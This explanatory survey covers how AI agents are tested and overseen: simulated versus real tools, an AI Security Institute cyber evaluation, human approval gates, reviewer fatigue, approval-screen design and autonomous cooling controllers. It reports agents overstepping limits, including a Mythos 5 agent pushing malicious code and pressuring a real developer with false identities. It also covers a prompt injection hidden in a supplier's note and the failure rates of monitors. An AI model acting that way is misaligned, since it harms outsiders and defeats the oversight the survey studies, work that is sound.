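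Older attempts had mixed results. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an experiment in which policies trained in the CybORG simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that, after a lot of engineering, moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware with "some success". *ARENA* (2026) proposes keeping the attack fixed and changing only the network, so that researchers can distinguish a failure to transfer from the effect of a harder attack.

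### Training without a separate simulator

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer problem by training their defender, FOE-Dreamer, directly in an emulated network. The network has eight machines, including public web servers, a database and three workstations. Scripted users browse, transfer files and query the database, and one of two scripted attackers starts from a machine it already controls. One attacker withdraws at signs of a trap, while the other usually continues. Every five seconds the defender can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set a decoy, or wait. A run lasts 100 steps, or about eight minutes.

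At that pace, the agent can take at most about 415,000 steps in three days with eight copies of the network running in parallel, and fewer once resets are included. Because trial and error is so slow, the agent uses this experience to learn a model of the network and does most of its practice inside the model. The model separates the effects of the defender's actions from the users' background activity, and another component predicts the attacker's next action.

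After three days of training, FOE-Dreamer's average loss was 48 against the cautious attacker and 38 against the bold one. The better of two standard learning algorithms lost 102 and 76 after the same training time, and a hand-written policy lost 138 and 88. Doing nothing was the worst option against both attackers, losing 178 and 285. In the Swedish study, doing nothing had beaten the hand-written policy every time, so how well a cautious agent scores depends heavily on the attackers and scoring that researchers choose.

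The study did not compare FOE-Dreamer with an agent trained in a simulator, so it doesn't show that training in emulation is better. It included no human operators and tested the agent only against the two attackers from training. FOE-Dreamer learned to predict the attacker from a record of the attacker's true actions, which a company would not have for a real intruder. When it was uncertain which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine, which disrupted users for no benefit. On a production network, those users would be employees or customers, and the company could not restore everything from a snapshot, as the researchers did after each eight-minute run.

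### Imitated tools and working tools

A language-model agent acts through tools, so a simulated environment needs substitutes for those tools. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a second language model to simulate them. Suppose the database agent asks to delete a table. The second model reads the deletion tool's description and the earlier steps, then writes a plausible reply, such as a confirmation that the table was deleted. No real table exists, so the test can include dangerous actions without risk.

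*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu has 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Human judges accepted 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks and the rest were false alarms, but this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions ToolEmu missed. If the model imitating the tools invents a confirmation step that the real deletion tool lacks, an agent can look careful in the test and then delete a real table on its first attempt.

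Language models now simulate tools for training agents as well as testing them. *CM2* (2026) describes such simulation as the dominant approach to training agents in tool use, because real tools take so much engineering to maintain. An agent could therefore learn habits from a model's inaccurate simulation of a tool. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests for such errors by having the simulating models predict how an environment changes after an action.

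Another option is to write ordinary programs that act as the tools. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes test environments in which the tools change an actual database or file containing invented data, so a deleted record stays deleted. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test of this general kind, tools update a record of the scenario in the computer's memory and never contact a real service or run a system command.

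*MCP-Persona* (2026) directly compares simulated and real tools. Its researchers recorded the real tools in use, set up the simulated ones in the same starting state, and compared the replies. On two measures of text similarity, replies from their coded tools were roughly three times as close to the real ones as replies from a baseline simulator. The baseline tended to give generic error messages where the real tools gave specific codes. An agent uses the error to decide what to do next, so a vague message might lead it to retry a command it should abandon. The comparison covers only the tools' replies, so it doesn't show whether an agent is more dangerous with the real tools.

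In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu and Carroll (2026) gave two models the same rules and prompts in 1,500 financial scenarios, first as chatbots that could only write text and then as agents with tools that could carry out transactions. The models never broke the rules as chatbots, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. What a model says it would do is therefore poor evidence of how it will act with tools. The transactions took place in a test environment, so the result doesn't show whether agents behave differently with real tools than with simulated ones.

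None of these studies counts the harmful actions the same agent takes on the same dangerous tasks with simulated tools and then with working ones.

### A test with live internet access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved much closer to real conditions. AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity evaluation. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

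The evaluation covered seven models and ran from 25 to 28 July, as Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on one of two cyber ranges. The institute gave the agents live internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It also switched off the providers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

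In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a real developer, who rejected it. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents could use. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no resulting harm.

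The overall rate was about 8% of runs, but it differed greatly between models. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* gives a rate of about one in five for that model. Only one of the remaining 79 runs, across six models, included unsanctioned actions. The Mythos 5 rate is rough because the runs were not fully independent, as an agent in one run could leave material that affected another.

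These figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use. Both models ran without the classifiers they normally have, so the test can't show how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have stopped. Most users also don't ask an agent to break into a computer, and an agent merging duplicate customer records has much less reason to contact strangers.

An emulated target is not enough to contain an agent with a live connection. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, because the institute had deliberately opened the route to the internet. The virtual machines protected the institute's own systems but not people outside. An ordinary coding agent with unrestricted internet access has the same route out, whatever its task.

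The institute also detected the activity late, on the last day of a four-day evaluation, then contained it within about an hour. The malicious code failed because someone outside the experiment rejected it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer controls on network access.

### When a model recognises a test

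Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort results in either direction. A model might behave more carefully than usual because it expects someone to check its work, then pass the test and cause damage after release. Or it might take more risks than usual because it assumes the people and systems around it aren't real.

The Mythos 5 agent's recorded reasoning fits the second pattern better. According to iTnews, the agent considered whether its surroundings were real and correctly judged that the software platform it was using probably was. But it appears to have wrongly concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

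This is evidence that a current model can question whether it is in a test and then act on a wrong answer. It doesn't establish that the mistake caused the behaviour, since the agent might have done the same if it had known the developers were outsiders. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain why it acts. To measure the effect, researchers could run the same task many times in two versions that differ only in how clearly they mark people as outsiders, and compare the rates of harmful action. The institute's 122 runs don't provide that comparison because they compared models and cyber ranges.

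Developers can't safely assume that an agent will know which parts of a test are real. If a test copy of a database contains customers' actual email addresses and the mail tool works, an agent that believes the customers are invented has no reason to hesitate before emailing them.

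## Controlled experiments on people who approve or reject an agent's proposals

An approval gate could stop that email, but only if the reviewer refuses it. Suppose the database agent asks permission to merge 400 duplicate customer records. The administrator has to notice that this request needs more thought than the dozens of harmless ones before it, understand what the command would do, judge whether that is acceptable, and refuse before the merge runs. A failure at any step lets a bad merge through. If the administrator succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, the gate stops only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of bad merges.

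### How reviewers miss a bad proposal

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with a usable result, or 39%. This was not quite an approval gate, because the agent's edits took effect at once, but participants still had to decide whether the work was fit to hand over.

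Most participants who missed a defect did not suspect a problem, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks with a rating. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time on the task was a better sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

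Participants' attention also faded quickly after they saw the agent's code fail the checks. When a hidden defect came immediately after such a failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A reviewer who is paying attention may still not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the damage. It gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Showing people everything the agent did isn't enough either. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they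 read lists of an agent's steps.

Researchers call lapses like these approval fatigue or automation bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests pile up. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Fatigue also leads people to turn off manual approval. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users switch on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

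### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The company compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

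The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other entries follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
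| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer, the person, or both blocked 943 dangerous commands, so adding the person raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had detected these at the same rate as dangerous commands in general. The commands that fooled the reviewer seem to have been harder for people too, although this is based on only six catches.

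The figure of 943 applies only if the person and the automated reviewer can each block a command. Many products instead have a program flag a risky command and then let a person decide. If people had behaved as they did in the experiment, that arrangement would have stopped only 137 of the 937 commands the automated reviewer caught. However, the testers received no warnings, and people may well take more care after one.

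Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but if the testers who got through the most prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells agents that are more useful when they can run for hours without interruption, and it published the figures in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default for many customers. It gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% doesn't measure how well the reviewer tells dangerous commands from safe ones. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts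 that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

The testers probably did worse than many real users would, because they had nothing of their own to lose and were working on an unfamiliar project, so they had less reason to know which files mattered. An administrator who has looked after a database for five years would recognise the name of the orders table. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but most of those are presumably harmless.

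These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often administrators would stop a dangerous command on their company's database, but they are less likely to explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice may be sensible, but it depends on people being much more careful with such changes than the testers were.

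### Physicians and a simulated patient

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people did far better. It took place in a simulated hospital ward with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

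Each physician examined the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's. Each physician saw six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme underdoses or overdoses. The physician could revise the prescription, and then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

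The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations on their own authority. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to a refusal.

They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe recommendations. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because there is no agreed best dose, and the physicians' own prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. A person who refused at random would stop the same share of safe and unsafe proposals, so the 54-percentage-point difference between 83% and 29% is a better measure of judgement than either rate alone.

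Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but no more at its explanations, the chart or the patient's monitor. They seem to have recognised a strange dose on sight without investigating why it was wrong. That works for an extreme dose but might not for one that is only slightly too high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose extreme doses, their results could overstate how often physicians would step in.

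A colleague could also persuade a physician to reverse a correct refusal. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians then accepted a dose they had just refused.

### Why the two results differ so much

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect a reviewer:

| | Testers | Physicians |
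|---|---|---|
| Frequency of danger | One command per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | Two recommendations in six |
| Time | Prompts interrupted other work | No time pressure; researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient |
| Expertise | Professional testers on an unfamiliar project | Specialists treating a familiar illness |
| Stakes | None, in an obvious test environment | None, in a realistic copy of a ward |
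| Own answer beforehand | No | Yes |
| Dangerous proposals stopped | 13.6% | 83% |
| Safe proposals stopped | Not reported | 29% |

No experiment has changed one of these conditions while keeping the rest the same, so nobody can say which matters most. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by showing the same commands to similar reviewers, with one command in three dangerous for half of them and one in a hundred for the other half.

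Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants lost vigilance faster after a single correct task, which suggests that rare dangers are harder to catch than frequent ones. Participants also fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. If feedback does help, a company could mix harmless test proposals into an administrator's queue and later show the administrator which ones they failed to catch.

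Dissanayake and colleagues report that programmers with more expertise fixed more of the hidden defects in code. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming expertise seems to matter more than experience with agents.

The medical evidence on expertise is less clear. In the simulated ward, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses and junior physicians stopped 79%, a difference too small to be reliable. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often, so they stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe doses, compared with 91% for senior physicians. An easy way to escalate a decision may help people who are unsure as much as several years of experience would.

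AI advice also influences specialists. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed written cases. Seeing an AI suggestion moved their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doctors who saw none. Adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect, and years of experience did not predict how closely a doctor followed the advice. The paper also cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Doctors probably find it much harder to spot a wrong diagnosis outside their specialty than an extreme dose within it.

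Neither experiment had real stakes, so there is little evidence on their effect. In interviews before their experiment, regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked important work more carefully. They may be right, but the confident participants who missed defects are a reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

### Rules that people write in advance

One response to approval fatigue is to let people decide in advance, as GitLab's per-tool permissions do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were needed for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport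 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, stopping 97 of 245 (40%), compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for people who had the model's help. After adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its difference from the group with the model's help was less certain. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions, so the stricter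 groups didn't get their results by refusing everything.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreaching actions still came back to them to approve or reject. They approved 133 of those, or 67%, while the group that saw every action approved 40%. The reason for the difference is unknown. Writing a rule may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

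People's stated preferences were also a weak guide to what they did. Participants' own rules triggered approval prompts for 56 actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yet people in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but after including the time to write them, they saved only about 13 seconds per person, a difference that may be due to chance. A longer test might favour the rules, because people write them once but continue to receive prompts. More specific rules might also help. For example, if a user always approves messages to one colleague, the software could offer a rule for that colleague alone.

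The second group's results bear on a question Anthropic's experiment left open, which is what people do when a program flags an action and leaves the decision to them. The model sent these participants all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones, and they approved 46% of the overreaching ones. Removing eight harmless prompts did not make them stricter than the people who saw everything. But the prompts did not say that a model had found anything suspicious, and the whole task took about two minutes, which is hardly long enough to cause fatigue.

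Some of the approved actions were also fairly harmless. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it. A rise in approved deletions is more worrying, and the rules group did approve a higher share of the requests to permanently delete an old work file, 59% compared with 35% in the first group. The simulation had no real consequences. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later to increase its size, though the people recruited at random showed the same pattern.

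### Screens that show what several actions add up to

An action submitted for approval can be harmless in itself and dangerous only because of earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

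The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, for a total of 960. One screen gave a short description of the action, and another gave its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth arranged the same facts as the log around a statement of the combined consequence, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

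| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, while approvals of legitimate requests fell by about six percentage points. The gap in refusal rates between unsafe and legitimate requests grew from 37 to 62 points, so reviewers became better at telling the two apart, not just stricter.

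Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each screen had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

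A six-point loss of legitimate approvals would matter more in most workplaces than in this experiment, because dangerous requests are much rarer there. Suppose reviewers handle 100,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and behave exactly as the volunteers did. Moving from the short description to the combined consequence would cut unsafe approvals from 55 to 24. It would also lead reviewers to refuse about 5,800 more legitimate requests and, if the median times are typical, add about 470 hours of work. That could be worthwhile if each unsafe request would leak customer records, but not if it would only misname a file. Reviewers who saw only one unsafe request in a thousand would probably also catch a smaller share of them than the volunteers did.

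The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in use a monitoring program would have to work out the consequence itself. In a test, the researchers' program detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. A confident but wrong statement could encourage the automation bias that the screen is supposed to prevent, and Hossain and colleagues leave testing this to later work. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but raised their false confidence.

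These experiments mostly had reviewers allow or refuse a single action, but products offer more options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which people approve a whole plan, edit an action before allowing it, or send it back with comments. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. A reviewer who does badly when judging single actions might do better with a plan, which shows the purpose of each step.

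### Whether advice improves decisions

Approval is only one way to combine people and AI, and there is a much larger body of research on whether such combinations make better decisions. Researchers pool the results with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations:

*g* ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

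with a small correction for studies with few participants.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference for several years, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an advisory deployment.

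The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One study in the collection shows both patterns. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

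Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average combination at the 36th percentile of the better party's scores.

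The second figure has less support than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments found that AI advice usually helps people, and that when the AI is better than the person at the task, giving the person the final say often produces worse results than the AI would alone.

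Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For the database agent, dividing the work would mean having a program block plainly destructive commands and asking the administrator only about things the program can't determine, such as whether two customers named Maria Silva are the same person.

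These averages measure performance on ordinary tasks, but an approval gate exists mainly to prevent rare disasters, so they can't show whether a gate is worth having. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause 1,000 hours of damage. Checking all 1,000 would take a person about 4.5 hours at 16.3 seconds each, the time Hossain's volunteers needed for the simplest prompt. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, saves 136 hours on average, so even a poor reviewer is far better than none. But if an automated reviewer already screens the commands and the person catches only an additional 0.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, the saving falls to about 6 hours. That is barely more than the time spent checking, and it doesn't account for legitimate commands the person wrongly refuses.

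## Field trials of advisory systems in cooling plants and hospitals

The time people spend checking an AI system's proposals also matters outside experiments. It helped end one of industry's best-known advisory deployments, a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres.

### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

DeepMind and Google built the system in 2016. It recommended settings, which the data centres' operators vetted and carried out. Two years later, as Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the companies let a successor control the cooling directly. The operators had learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they said following it took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings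 without the manual work.

The successor reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the energy use of different combinations of actions, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy within its safety limits. At one decision every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator needed two minutes to vet and enter each one, the job would take 9.6 hours a day.

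Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which act before a command takes effect. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the chosen action against limits the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system checks it again against a separate list. A fault in the cloud software can't remove this last check because it happens on site.

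Two more safeguards run continuously. One monitors for breaches of the safety limits, and the other keeps the cloud system and the plant in communication. The other four are for when something goes wrong. After a breach, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state, and the handover is gradual to avoid a sudden change in the equipment. The older rule-based controller can take over, and an operator can override the AI or switch it off at any time.

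None of the eight requires a person to approve individual actions. The operators now set the limits and decide when to leave AI control, so the system has bounded autonomy. The companies confined it to a narrower range of operating conditions than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

The reported improvement over historical performance, measured as the energy needed for each unit of cooling, was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. Part of it may be seasonal, since the nine months included a winter and one operator praised the system for exploiting cold weather. The comparison included no parallel group of data centres under the old controls. Gamble and Gao also don't give the savings from the advisory system, so readers can't calculate how much the switch to direct control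 added. Nor do they report how often the safeguards intervened, so the safeguards may have prevented accidents or may rarely have been needed.

Researchers disagree about whether the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. Engineers have long used predictive control, in which a controller predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller went beyond predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane, write in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is "similar" to the one in the data centres. For safety, the label matters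 less than whether a system deliberately tries unfamiliar actions on working equipment. Gamble and Gao don't mention any such exploration.

### Whether advisory tools turn into agents

The case is relevant to an older argument about advanced AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the user to drive.

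According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so he expected that they could build an AI without the execution step. He thought that even a very intelligent AI of this kind would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

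Gwern Branwen's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, accepts that people can build such tools but argues that they won't keep using these tools. His first reason is economic. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. With *h* at 50%, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed, and a competitor who removes the person can go faster. As the AI improves, people also lose the skill to check it, until they introduce more errors than they correct.

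His second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to try next and so collect the data they most need, while a tool can only use the data it receives. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure towards them to persist.

The Google case fits the first argument fairly well. The calculation step stayed, and software took over the execution step from people. Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated, but this also made it easy to turn the tool into an agent. However, the pressure to make this change came from the operators' workload, and Gamble and Gao mention no competitor. The agent that replaced the tool also had to work within narrower limits, so it differed from the unrestricted agents that worried both writers.

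Branwen's example of an agent displacing a tool is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to choosing videos with reinforcement learning. According to Rawat, though, the learned policy was only one of several programs that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations and built the page. Rawat finds that other companies also tend to give a learned policy one narrow part of a decision and leave the rest to an established system.

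Some systems have remained advisory, such as ExxonMobil's adviser on well equipment, where a wrong choice is irreversible. In a cooling plant, a poor setting can be corrected five minutes later, which probably made it much easier for Google to stop requiring approval of each action.

One case can show that an advisory system may become an agent even when its users are experienced and free to refuse, but not how often this happens, especially since companies are more likely to announce a successful upgrade than to report that a system still only gives advice. Views on the wider tool-versus-agent debate have also dated quickly. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter judged both sides "fairly wrong" because AI had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The second claim is now out of date, because coding agents edit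 files and run commands.

### A cooling controller that learned on working buildings

Luo and colleagues give far more detail than Gamble and Gao. They tested a controller called BCOOLER at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site has a chiller plant, which cools water that circulates to cool the air. Hand-written rules normally control which of the plant's machines run and set their target temperatures and flow rates.

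An operator had to flip a switch to enable AI control, but after that the building's control system accepted BCOOLER's settings every five minutes without human approval, subject to its own safety checks. The deployment was therefore not advisory, although the paper calls BCOOLER's outputs "recommendations".

BCOOLER uses ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting points. Each network takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed action, made up of 12 settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, and predicts the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that have to stay within limits. The developers' software retrained the networks every day on data through the latest day, so each version made only about 288 decisions before the next one replaced it. Even a day without violations could rule out only a violation rate above about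 1%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 failure-free trials.

At each step the controller generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. All of them already satisfy the limits on the settings themselves, such as the lowest permitted chiller temperature, and these limits the software can guarantee. The limits on future sensor readings are harder, because they depend on what the plant and the weather do next. For each candidate, the ten networks give ten predictions of each reading. If μ is their average, σ their standard deviation and *u* the upper limit, the controller keeps the candidate only if

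μ + ασ ≤ *u*.

The multiplier α sets how much the networks' disagreement counts against an action. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.0 °C, and the controller is considering two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted temperature | Value tested with α = 1 | Value tested with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 6.7, allowed | 6.9, allowed |
| B | 6.3 ± 0.6 °C | 6.9, allowed | 7.5, rejected |

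B has a lower predicted temperature than A, but the networks' predictions for B vary more. When α is 1, both candidates pass and the controller can choose whichever is expected to use less energy, but when α is 2, only A passes.

Luo and colleagues set α at 1. If σ measured the true uncertainty and errors followed a bell curve, B would have about a 12% chance of exceeding the limit and A about a 0.6% chance, yet both would pass. σ measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ. All ten are trained on the same data, so their predictions can match and still be wrong, for instance after a fault that is absent from the data. The filter keeps the plant within its limits only as far as the predictions are right, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

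On 95% of steps, the controller takes the remaining candidate with the lowest μ + ασ for energy, which favours actions on which the networks' predictions agree. On the other 5%, or about 14 times a day, it explores by picking at random, with better odds for candidates that have a low μ − ασ, which favours actions on which the predictions differ. Suppose one action is predicted to use 500 ± 10 kilowatts and another 505 ± 40. Normally the controller compares 510 with 545 and takes the first. When exploring, it compares 490 with 465 and is more likely to pick the second, which might turn out to use less energy.

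Exploratory actions have to pass the same filter as all the others. This is stricter than in the simulated shielding experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, where agents ignored the shield on 5% of steps. Deliberate exploration on equipment that people depend on is unusual.

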